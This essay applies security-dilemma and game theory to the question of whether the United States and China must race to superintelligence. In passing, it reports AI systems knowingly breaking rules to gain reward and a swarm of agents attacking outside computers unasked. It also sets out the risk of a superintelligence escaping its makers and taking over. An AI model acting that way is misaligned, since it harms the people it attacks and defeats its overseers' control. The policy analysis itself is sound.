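# Misperceived rival intentions and the AI race between the United States and China

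## The belief that a rival wants superintelligence

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence, and many American politicians and company heads describe their competition as a race that one side will win. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. President Donald Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both as signs that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. The narrative depends on the belief that China's government wants the most powerful AI anyone can build and would use it to dominate.

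Patrick Dugan, an independent AI researcher, disputed the belief that China wants superintelligence in a 2026 opinion piece for the Daily Caller News Foundation, *Trump Can Totally Reshape AI Race During China Visit. Here's How*. He compared it to the domino theory, the Cold War belief that if one country fell to communism its neighbours would follow, which helped lead the United States into the Vietnam War. He wrote that America's new domino theory is that superintelligence is easy to control and that China desires it. In his view, Chinese leaders "do not desire superintelligence, they fear they need it to compete".

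Dugan's reasons are mostly ideological. He argues that the Chinese Communist Party has kept Leninism but dropped Marxism since Deng Xiaoping opened the economy. It seeks wealth and power because it thinks power brings stability, and it measures progress by how many people it lifts out of poverty. In his view, such a party has little reason to want a machine that might end human history, and it would regulate AI research paternalistically if it didn't fear the next large American model. So he wants Trump to offer Beijing a treaty.

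This is weak evidence. Dugan quotes no Chinese document, and on his premises, a party that will do whatever brings wealth and power might want superintelligence very much. But his piece briefly states an argument that several scholars make more carefully, and it correctly identifies the disputed point as the difference between wanting superintelligence and fearing to be without it.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most mental work at least as well as skilled people. The definition is vague enough that a few researchers think existing systems already meet it. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice, though they still treat it as a theoretical possibility. It could follow AGI quickly if AI systems took over the work of improving AI and each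 generation built a better one in less time. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, but Dugan and the scholars use the term only in the narrower sense.

### What a rival can do, what it wants, and what others believe it wants

Arguments about China easily conflate what it can build, what it wants, and what Americans believe it wants. The political scientist Charles Glaser separates such things in a theory he set out in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) and summarised for general readers in GW Research (2011), his university's magazine. He argues that a state choosing a strategy should consider its own motives, its material position (how powerful it is, and how easy it is to attack or defend), and what it knows about its rival's motives.

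When Glaser wrote, Iran had only the prospect of a nuclear arsenal, while Britain had a well-established one. Iran still worried Washington much more, because of what Americans believed about the two governments. Glaser thinks the same kind of belief explains the deepest disagreements in American foreign policy. During the Cold War, for example, hawks and doves could look at the same Soviet missiles and disagree about whether the Soviet Union was bent on expansion or frightened.

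Glaser divides states, for simplicity, into two types. A security seeker wants a capability mainly so as not to be without it if a rival has it. A greedy state wants it to gain over others, even if nobody threatens it. A farmer who buys a pump strong enough to drain the river she shares with a neighbour could have either motive. She may have heard that he is about to buy one and fear being left without water, in which case she would not have bought hers if he had no plans to buy. Or she may want to force him to sell his land by cutting off his water, in which case she would buy the pump whatever he did. The neighbour sees the pump and has to guess her motive. He may also overlook the possibility that she wants to water her crops, which is roughly the position of a government that wants AI for its factories and hospitals.

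A useful test is to ask whether a state would still want something if it were sure its rival would never have it. Dugan claims that China would not want superintelligence in that case. The claim does not cover China's other aims, such as those over Taiwan. A government may also contain some people who would still want superintelligence and others who would not, and a state's position can change.

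Whether a rival is greedy or merely insecure matters because the two cases call for conflicting responses. Against a greedy state, the standard prescription is deterrence, which means building up military advantages, communicating resolve and weakening the adversary (Glaser 2024, *Fear Factor*). If the rival is merely insecure, those steps can frighten it into doing what they were meant to prevent. Scholars call this the security dilemma, in which what one state does to be safer makes another less safe, so both may arm although neither wants to attack. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easy and preparations for defence look just like preparations for attack.

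AI fits that description rather well. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, pointed out early that military planners can't be sure how a rival will use AI or how powerful it will become. Inspectors also can't count AI the way they count missiles, because the same data centre can serve a hospital or a cyber command.

Competition between security seekers is not always a mistake. Glaser accepts that under some conditions competing, and even going to war, is the best strategy for a state that fears for its security. China could therefore race without being greedy, and the United States might not be safe if it declined to race, even if China wanted only security.

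### The chain behind "we must win"

The argument that the United States must win the race requires more than China wanting superintelligence. China must also get it if the United States slows down, be able to control it, and then dominate for good. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals permanently. An essay published by the Lowy Institute describes how a superintelligence might provide this advantage, either by crippling the adversary's military command through cyberattack or by improving itself until its owner's scientific lead is beyond reach.

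People who accept the full chain of assumptions tend to state it as a single thought. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America pauses for safety, its people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects this remark and several others like it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find that this reasoning assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's safety depends on who that is, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. The second assumption includes the further assumption that AGI can be controlled, which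 should be listed separately because it can be false even if all the others are true.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not, at least for now, guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley. Those who think otherwise can point to companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts the American Enterprise Institute's argument that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The institute, another think tank, cited a roadmap towards superintelligence from Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. A company's ambitions are some evidence of its country's, but weaker evidence of its government's. China's aims may also depend on events. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*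 (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman write that even a China that was not racing would probably start overnight if the United States reached superintelligence.

**China will get superintelligence if America slows down.** Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects pull ahead. This assumes that China would keep its pace if America slowed down, but laboratories that are behind learn from those ahead. OpenAI did not disclose its method when it released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, yet four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own. Arbel and Tokson infer that faster American progress speeds up China's. If so, a slower America would slow China too, though probably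 by less, since they also think that o1 moved the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories can innovate for themselves. Amodei's limit is also difficult to apply in practice. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (2026), describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

**China will be able to control it.** This half of Dugan's domino theory has less to do with China than the other half. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and capable systems often find unintended ways to score. Rendall and colleagues cite incidents from the summer of 2026 in which AI systems knowingly broke rules in pursuit of reward. They argue that if a superintelligence escaped its makers, it might itself end up at the top of the international order. It would then endanger Americans whether China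 or the United States had built it, so building it first would not protect anyone.

Those who believe that China will gain a decisive strategic advantage and dominate for good seem to assume that a state can get far enough ahead in AI to overpower every rival, including the one just behind it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this. Overpowering a rival may take a much larger lead, say AI at level 30 against level 15, and a rival who is falling behind can steal the leading model or sabotage the data centre that runs it. They judge that AI companies' security could not keep out a determined state. CNAS stress that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and weapons at a bearable cost, and might fail. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. However, leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced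 chip-making machines have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson concede those cases, but attribute them to factories and craft knowledge that are much harder to copy than software.

For illustration, someone who thinks each of the four links is 70 per cent likely, given the links before it, should put the probability of the whole chain at about 24 per cent (0.7⁴). That is far lower than the slogans imply, but few governments would ignore a one-in-four chance of permanent subjection.

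Using an intelligence explosion to strengthen the last link also weakens the one before it. An intelligence explosion is the best reason to expect a lead that nobody can close, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it is also a reason to expect the leader to lose control, because events would move fast and leave little time for caution. Sullivan and Feldman's framework does not account for this tension. They sort the future into eight worlds by asking whether superintelligence is achievable, whether rivals can easily catch up, and whether China is racing, and they advise Washington to prepare for all eight. They treat loss of control as a risk to manage within those worlds, though it could have been a fourth question.

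### The competition in December 2026

American companies lead Chinese ones by roughly six to nine months among released models. The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports those scores and says the gap could reach nine months as Washington tightens access to chips and American companies crack down on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In May, a US government testing centre estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind,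 according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The main dissent is from Bloomberg Intelligence, which measured a gap of only 3 per cent in October, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That figure comes from a single benchmark, with scores of 81.1 and 83.4, and a few points near the top of a test can represent months of work.

A seven-month lag describes China's capabilities, but it is consistent with both a government straining to catch up and one content to follow at a distance and copy what works. People who accept the same measurements therefore still disagree about what they mean. Some think Washington and Beijing race because each mistakes the other's fear for ambition. Others hold that the United States must race whatever China intends, since intentions can change and the United States may never regain a lost lead. Still others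 think people in America who gain from alarm, including AI companies, have exaggerated the threat. They disagree about whether China would pursue superintelligence if it were sure America would not, whether the answer should change American policy, who benefits from the belief that China would, and whether either government could show its intentions in a way the other could check.

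## The view that rivals race because each misreads the other's fear

Two states that seek only security can end up in a race because each believes the other is determined to build and takes the other's building as confirmation. People who hold this view about AI need to believe only that Chinese and American leaders would both settle for a world without superintelligence, and that neither side knows this about the other. They can believe this without thinking that either country's leaders are kind.

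The modern version of the idea dates from the start of the Cold War. John Herz, an American political scientist, named the security dilemma in 1950, and the British historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same problem a year later. Xiao (2025) writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that Herz blamed it partly on the lack of any authority above states that could protect them. Butterfield was more interested in the psychology. He thought that people feel their own fear vividly and find it very hard to imagine that they frighten anyone else.

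Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, developed this idea into a theory, first in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* and then in an article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978). The article explains why peaceful states alarm each other in some cases but not others.

### The mistake at the centre of a spiral

The farmer bought a strong pump because she feared that her neighbour would leave her without water. She knows that she will never drain the river, and this is so obvious to her that she assumes it is obvious to him. When he buys a larger pump, she thinks he has nothing to fear from her, so she concludes that he is after her water. He reasons the same way about her next purchase.

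Jervis describes two linked failures of empathy. A state fails to see that its own arms alarm others, so it also fails to see that others may be arming out of alarm. His example is a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that the treaty was aimed only at armed aggression. Senator Tom Connally concluded that a nation with no plans for aggression had no reason to fear the treaty. Acheson agreed, and suggested reminding any nation that felt threatened of the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which he said would worry only burglars.

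By this reasoning, a Soviet complaint about NATO was an admission of hostile intent. Both men could believe this without being foolish or dishonest, because they were sure of their own side's good intentions and assumed that Moscow was sure of those intentions too.

A government that makes this mistake also wrongly sees expense as the only drawback of arming, so when in doubt it buys more weapons to be safe. It neglects other ways to become safer, such as addressing the rival's reasonable complaints.

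The dispute over AI chips follows the same pattern. Washington justifies its export controls on grounds of national security. Xiao writes that Beijing sees them as an attempt to contain China's AI, preserve American hegemony and deny China a legitimate right to technological progress. China has responded by developing its own chips, and Alvin Graylin, the technology executive who wrote the Asia Society essay on the AI race, thinks the controls have sped this up. An American official who is certain that the controls threaten no legitimate Chinese interest will see the chip programme as a bid for supremacy and want tighter controls, even though a government that only feared for its supply of chips would start the same programme.

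Frightened states can race even when neither misreads the other. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts fed by misperception, and distinguish these from tragic conflicts, which stem from competition for security. In a tragic conflict, each government may understand that the other could be frightened, but not dare to rely on that. The difference matters for policy because explaining your intentions to a rival might correct a misperception, but it won't do much if the rival already understands your explanation and can't tell whether it is true.

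### Why AI is a hard case

Given the security dilemma, Jervis asks, "why are we not all dead?" Part of his answer is that the dilemma is weaker when attacking is hard, or when others can tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack.

How easy it is to attack affects arms races because it changes what each side has to spend. If defence is cheap, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's answer is smaller still, and the race settles down. If attack is cheap, each side has to respond quickly and strongly. In a crisis, easy attack can also give a state a reason to strike first, because it may expect to lose by waiting.

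If defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, a frightened state can buy only the defensive kind, and its neighbours can see that it has done so. Jervis describes four possible security worlds, depending on whether the two kinds of weapon look different and whether attack or defence has the advantage. The safest is the one in which defence has the advantage and looks different from attack. In the most dangerous, attack has the advantage and the two look alike, so a state that wants only safety has to arm as an aggressor would.

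Nobody knows yet whether AI will favour attack or defence. Rendall and colleagues collect reasons to worry that it will favour attack. AI might help invent biological weapons, find the submarines and mobile launchers on which nuclear deterrence depends, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's reply that a threatened state could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

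People who expect a decisive strategic advantage have a different worry. If the first state to reach superintelligence could disarm all the others, waiting for proof of a rival's intentions would be as dangerous as waiting for it to attack, and the only defence would be to reach superintelligence first. This would be the AI equivalent of what Jervis considers the most vicious form of the security dilemma, in which expansion is the only route to security. Believing in such an advantage would be enough to cause a race, even if the belief were false. In 1914 the European powers thought that whoever moved first could gain an insurmountable advantage, and they learned only after the war began that trenches and machine guns favoured defenders.

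AI also makes attack and defence hard to tell apart. Meserole pointed out that militaries build it into tanks, aircraft, submarines, command centres and supply systems rather than buying it as a separate weapon. A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both those who want to patch them and those who want to exploit them. He also noted that because companies develop most AI for sale, each government can learn something from the market about what the other can do. If both sides imposed strict controls on trade, they would lose that source of information and become more uncertain about each other. Chinese companies still publish many of their models and methods, so outsiders know a good deal about what these can do, but much less about what Beijing wants them for.

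AI belongs in or near the worst of the four worlds if a decisive advantage is possible. Otherwise, AI is only hard to interpret, and states that seek only security could live with some uncertainty about each other.

### The race as a game

Jervis compared the security dilemma to Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they trap a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but he will chase the rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. Slantchev notes, in a review of a book by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, that analysts of international politics usually assume states are in a prisoner's dilemma. On the spiral view, they may be in a stag hunt without knowing it.

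In this example, two states each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives invented numbers for the value of each outcome to the state that is choosing.

| Choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Security seeker holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Security seeker races | 3 | 2 |
| Greedy state holds back | 4 | 0 |
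| Greedy state races | 5 | 2 |

The two types of state differ only in how much they value leading. A greedy state values leading at 5, more than mutual restraint, so it races whatever it expects its rival to do. A security seeker likes mutual restraint best and lagging least, so its choice depends on what it thinks the rival will do.

Let q be the probability the security seeker assigns to the rival holding back. On average, holding back is then worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Holding back is better only if 4q > 2 + q, or q > 2/3.

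A greedy rival never holds back. So if the security seeker thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that its rival is greedy, q can't reach 2/3, even if it trusts every security seeker to hold back, and it races. If the rival is really another security seeker with the same doubt, the rival races too. Although neither has reasoned badly, they get 2 each instead of the 4 each they could have had by both holding back.

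Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, prove the result for any payoffs with this shape and point out that peace requires each side to trust the other. Suppose Beijing were certain the United States was a security seeker, while Washington thought China was probably greedy. Washington would race, and Beijing would expect that and race as well, even though it had no doubts about American motives.

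Below 1/3, restraint is possible but not assured. If each state expects the other to hold back, both do. If each expects the other to race, both race, because racing then gives each 2 rather than 0. This can happen even when both governments are certain that the other's aims are peaceful. Speeches about winning the AI race are worrying partly because they may change what each government expects the other to do without changing what either wants.

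Planners can also forget that mutual restraint is an option. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author favoured building a line there after comparing what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. He did not mention the possibility that neither would.

The result is sensitive to the value of lagging. Jervis thinks that the fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. If lagging meant permanent subjection, we might value it at −10 instead of 0. A security seeker would then race unless it was more than 12/13 (about 92 per cent) sure of its rival's restraint. Americans disagreed about how bad lagging would be when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive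 a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

Fear of the race itself has the opposite effect. If the payoff when both sides race is only 1, because either might lose control of what it builds, a security seeker can tolerate up to a 1/2 chance that its rival is greedy. So American policy could change a great deal if people changed their minds about how bad it is to lag or how dangerous it is to race, even if their views of China stayed the same.

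This helps only up to a point. If racing became even worse than lagging, a greedy state would also hold back once it was convinced that its rival would race. But each greedy state would then want to convince the other that nothing could stop it from racing. Jervis identifies this as the game of Chicken, in which pretending not to understand the danger can be a useful tactic.

### What a rival's racing is evidence of

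Suppose two American officials each initially see a 1/4 chance that China is greedy, which is low enough for restraint to be possible. They then see China race. Their conclusion should depend on how often they think a security seeker would race too.

The first official thinks that security seekers never race. For her, China's racing proves that China is greedy. The second thinks that security seekers in China's position would race nine times in ten. By Bayes' rule, his new estimate is the probability that China is greedy and races, divided by the probability that it races at all:

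0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.9) = 0.27

He has moved from 25 per cent to 27 per cent on the evidence that took her to 100.

The first official makes the same mistake as Acheson. She thinks China has nothing to fear from the United States, so she can't see why a frightened China would race. From then on she will want to race whatever China offers. The second official won't want to hold back while China is racing, since that would leave the United States with 0. But his estimate is still below 1/3, so he could think a mutual halt worth proposing. Anyone whose estimate starts at 1/4 and who thinks security seekers race at least two-thirds of the time will stay at or below 1/3.

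The calculation gives him no reason to worry less about China, though. If frightened states nearly always race, he learns almost nothing from seeing China race, and still thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that China is greedy. Racing fits both fear and greed, but people who hold the spiral view sometimes write as if showing that fear could explain a rival's behaviour proved that it did. He would learn much more from seeing China hold back, because in this game only a security seeker ever does. Outside the game, a greedy state might hold back because it lacked chips or wanted to lull its rival.

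Professional judgements of a rival's motives can change greatly. By the mid-1970s, according to surveys that Jervis cites, 36 per cent of American military officers thought Soviet motives were mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had been divided over whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or only to expand. This change doesn't show which generation of officers was right.

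### Whether clear-headed states would still race

Jervis thought that spirals happen partly because leaders don't understand them. If he was right, leaders who understood spirals better would escape them. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, examined whether rational, unbiased states would still grow more suspicious as they armed.

In Kydd's model, a state is either greedy or a security seeker, and it gathers imperfect intelligence about its rival that leaves it either trusting or fearful. It doesn't know the rival's motives or how frightened the rival is. In the equilibrium that produces a spiral, trusting security seekers don't build arms and fearful ones do. A build-up is then evidence of greed, though not proof, and a rival who sees it is right to become more afraid. So states can fall into a spiral without any psychological bias. Kydd also finds that states that are weak,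 or that stand to lose a lot from arms races and war, are the most likely to hold back to show that they mean no harm.

Andrew Kydd's later work gives the spiral view less support. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), he concluded that spirals between states that want only security are probably a small proportion of the conflicts we observe, especially as states get better information. If so, when two states are in a serious conflict, we should usually suspect that at least one of them wants more than security.

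Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this depends on looking at a single encounter. When states meet repeatedly, tragic conflict can be quite likely even if the chance of misperceiving any one act is tiny. The outcome depends on whether a state knows when its rival has misperceived it. If both sides can see that a misperception has occurred, they eventually learn to cooperate, but if only one can, their beliefs diverge and the conflict may become permanent. Their example of such divergence is the visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, which most Americans considered consistent with the status quo and China considered a significant escalation.

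They also find that it can help if one state chooses first and the other sees its choice. With the numbers in the table, a first state that races gets only 2, because the second will race too. If it holds back, it gets 4 from a security seeker, who will hold back in return, and 0 from a greedy state. Holding back is therefore the better choice as long as the chance of greed is below 1/2, a higher limit than 1/3. But the benefit depends on the second state seeing the first's choice correctly. If it mistakes restraint for racing one time in four, the limit falls back to 1/3. Restraint is harder to observe in AI than in nuclear arms, because a training run that a company decided not to start can't be photographed as easily as an empty missile silo.

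In Kydd's model, states are of a few distinct types, and security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) shows that this result can fail when states differ by degree. In its model, each government has a cost of arming that only it knows. Almost all governments would prefer that nobody armed, but a few have such low costs that they arm whatever the others do.

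In an example with made-up figures, a government loses 100 if it is unarmed against an armed rival and gains 1 from having a lead. Governments' private costs of arming are spread evenly from 0 to 90. The 1.1 per cent of governments with a cost below 1 arm whatever they expect. A government with a cost of 2 would rather not arm, but it faces a 1.1 per cent chance of losing 100 if it doesn't, so it arms too. Once every government in that position does the same, the share that arms is 2.3 per cent. A government with a cost of 3 then arms as well, and the share rises again. After 25 steps every government arms, including those for which arming is nearly as bad as being left defenceless.

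The two governments reason through all 25 steps before either has done anything. Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race can be the only equilibrium, however rare truly aggressive governments are. This requires that, for any cost c, the share of governments whose cost of racing is c or less be at least c/d, where d is the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival. The chain of reasoning breaks if low-cost governments are too scarce. It can also break if one side's preferences become known to both, when aggressive types are rare enough. Nobody can say whether the condition holds for AI, since it depends on how much each government thinks the other might mind racing. But there is a lot of uncertainty about this, which makes the condition easier to meet.

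Baliga and Sjöström's other theorem shows that talk can make a race less likely, even though every government wants its rival to disarm and so has reason to claim to be peaceful. In the equilibrium they find, governments with a moderate inclination to arm announce that they are hawks. All others announce that they are doves, including the most aggressive, which are lying. When two declared hawks meet, neither arms, because each has shown that it isn't one of the liars. When a declared hawk meets a declared dove, both arm. Two declared doves hold back unless one of them is lying. The moderate governments don't mind being known as hawks, because they care most about matching what the rival does, and the announcements let them predict it. If the most aggressive governments are rare enough, talk reduces the chance of a race from certainty to almost zero.

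No foreign ministry would run its diplomacy this way, and the model always has another equilibrium in which both states ignore what the other says. But it does show that unenforceable talk can sometimes stop a race between states that would rather not have one, though not between states in a prisoner's dilemma. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935 that he had no intention of keeping.

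### Misreading in the AI race

Several writers who apply this view to AI describe a misreading that began in Washington. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, concludes in a 2026 chapter titled "The most dangerous fiction" that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, agree that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They aren't convinced that the United States has consistently raced either. It has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and neither country shows as much secrecy as surrounded the nuclear arms race.

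They worry that the story could come true, because if Americans believe in the race and act on that belief, China may feel compelled to join. In the game, this is the case in which the chance of greed is low but both sides race because each expects the other to. This is a more modest claim than that the two countries are already in a spiral, since one side holds a false belief but the other hasn't yet reacted in a way that would seem to confirm it.

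The phrase "at least in public" is the weak point, because a Chinese government that wanted superintelligence and preferred not to alarm Washington would also avoid talking about it. The absence of public racing is some evidence against greed, but the easier it is to hide a large programme, the weaker that evidence is.

Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, explains the misreading with game theory. He thinks Washington treats AI as a one-round prisoner's dilemma, although the two countries can observe and respond to each other's actions year after year. He considers a stag hunt a better model. In his version, the stag is superintelligence, and the United States is chasing it alone. China is catching hares, meaning practical AI for its factories and hospitals and for customers in developing countries. He wants both countries to concentrate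 on hares for now and pursue the stag together later, when they know more about the dangers.

The stag hunt analogy doesn't quite work. A lone hunter can't catch a stag, but an American company might well build a superintelligence without Chinese help. Graylin would answer that the resulting advantage wouldn't last, which may be true but is a separate argument. Hunting hares is also safe whatever the other hunter does, so if Graylin is right about the payoffs, the United States could turn to practical AI now without trusting China, and there would be no security dilemma to solve. In Jervis's version, the stag was mutual restraint, which is valuable only if the other side also holds back.

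Graylin is more persuasive about what Washington overlooks. It tends to see Chinese AI as a single state-directed project, when Chinese laboratories mostly compete with each other for customers. He says that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025. He admits that the Chinese state can still direct these companies when it thinks critical interests are at stake, and that the national-security part of the competition may be a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The second concession is a large one, because the fear of a Chinese superintelligence is mainly about national security.

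Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, treats the misreading as mutual and asks both countries to reconsider how they perceive each other. Xiao proposes remedies that include technical discussions of AI risks and agreement on which sensitive areas are off limits, so that those areas don't keep growing.

All of this advice assumes that the rival is seeking security, and the theory also warns that assuming so wrongly is an equally serious mistake. Jervis's 1976 book set the spiral model beside what course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call the deterrence model. In both, a state adopts a policy because it expects the rival to comply, but the policy leads to war. The spiral model describes a state that threatens a frightened rival, while the deterrence model describes one that tries to appease an aggressive rival. Jervis thinks that people alert to the security dilemma are more prone to appeasing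 an aggressor. The British had learned from the First World War that fear could start a war nobody wanted, which is partly why they believed Hitler's grievances were limited and legitimate.

Even a correct reading of a rival's intentions might not stay correct, because, as Jervis says, decision makers cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path. If Washington knew for certain that in 2026 Beijing wanted only security, it would still have to wonder what Beijing would want once it was ahead.

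## The view that the United States must race whatever China intends

People who accept that frightened states often behave like aggressive ones may still want the United States to build superintelligence first. They may think that China wants to dominate, and that wrongly doubting this is more dangerous than wrongly believing it. They may think that nobody can know what China wants now, let alone in ten years. Or they may think that China's motives make little difference, because a frightened China would build superintelligence too. People often treat these as one argument, but good evidence that Beijing was merely afraid would greatly weaken the first and barely affect the other two.

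### The lesson of the 1930s

In Jervis's deterrence model, an aggressor suspects that its opponents are weak or unwilling to fight, so it tests them over something small. If they give way, the aggressor expects them to do so again and demands more. When they finally decide to resist, the aggressor doesn't believe them, and this leads to the war they were trying to avoid. To prevent such a war, a state has to show early, on issues that hardly seem worth a fight, that it is able and willing to fight.

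The standard example is Hitler. Britain and France let him send troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and at Munich in 1938 they agreed to let him take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. After he occupied Prague in March 1939, Britain promised to defend Poland, but by then the promise was hard to believe. According to notes of a meeting that August, Hitler told his generals that he had seen his enemies at Munich and they were little worms. He invaded Poland ten days later.

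In AI, giving way would mean letting China catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a military advantage comparable only with that of nuclear weapons, and wrote in 2024 that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) treats this as the central assumption of the case for racing. The assumption makes the case more urgent than the 1930s comparison does. Britain could still rearm after Munich, but if Aschenbrenner is right, a country that learned China's true intentions only after China had superintelligence would have no time to respond.

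A month after the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, Katzke and Futerman noted that the idea had not yet changed American military or industrial policy much. Most of Washington wanted a general technological lead over China, which a country can pursue without racing to superintelligence. People use "winning the AI race" to mean either aim, but most objections to racing to superintelligence don't apply to seeking better chips and more factories.

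Dario Amodei set out a fuller strategy, which he called an "entente", in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually even its rivals might find it better to join than to compete. He hoped that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, published in The Wall Street Journal in January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, urged the incoming administration to seize a "historic advantage".

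By September 2026, Amodei was also arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers without being asked to. But he made protecting the lead over China a condition for slowing down, according to the Hungarian news site Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026). He still wanted to deny China advanced chips and chip-making machines, and to stop smuggling and unauthorised distillation. The day after the essay appeared, he said in an interview that his proposal's hardest dilemma would arise if China chose not to slow down, as Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports.

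He wants the lead because of what an authoritarian government might do with it. Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, published in May 2026, describes a bad scenario in which China catches up with or overtakes the United States, authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI, and the best models automate repression on a large scale. That outcome would be terrible even if China had begun its AI programme out of fear.

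Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) complains that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how large the lead would have to be, how long it would have to last, and how a slightly better model would defeat a country with more factories, engineers, energy or allies. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the newsletter ChinAI, goes further and compares the company's beliefs about China to religious doctrine, held without regard for contrary evidence. That comparison doesn't refute the beliefs, but Bauschard's questions do need answers.

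A more basic weakness of the comparison with Hitler is that it cannot establish whether China is an aggressor or merely frightened, which is the point in dispute. The comparison with 1914 cannot establish this either. Hitler's case illustrates what happens when a state treats an aggressor as merely frightened, and 1914 illustrates what happens when it treats a frightened state as an aggressor.

Deterrence also works by making a threat conditional. Under Britain's guarantee to Poland, Hitler could avoid war with Britain by leaving Poland alone. A race to superintelligence gives Beijing no such option, because the United States would keep building however China behaved. The American programme would look more like deterrence if Washington offered to stop when China accepted a verifiable limit. The coalition in Amodei's 2024 essay was conditional to a small degree, since it offered rewards to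 those who stopped competing, but its rivals had to accept inferiority first.

### Planning for what China could do

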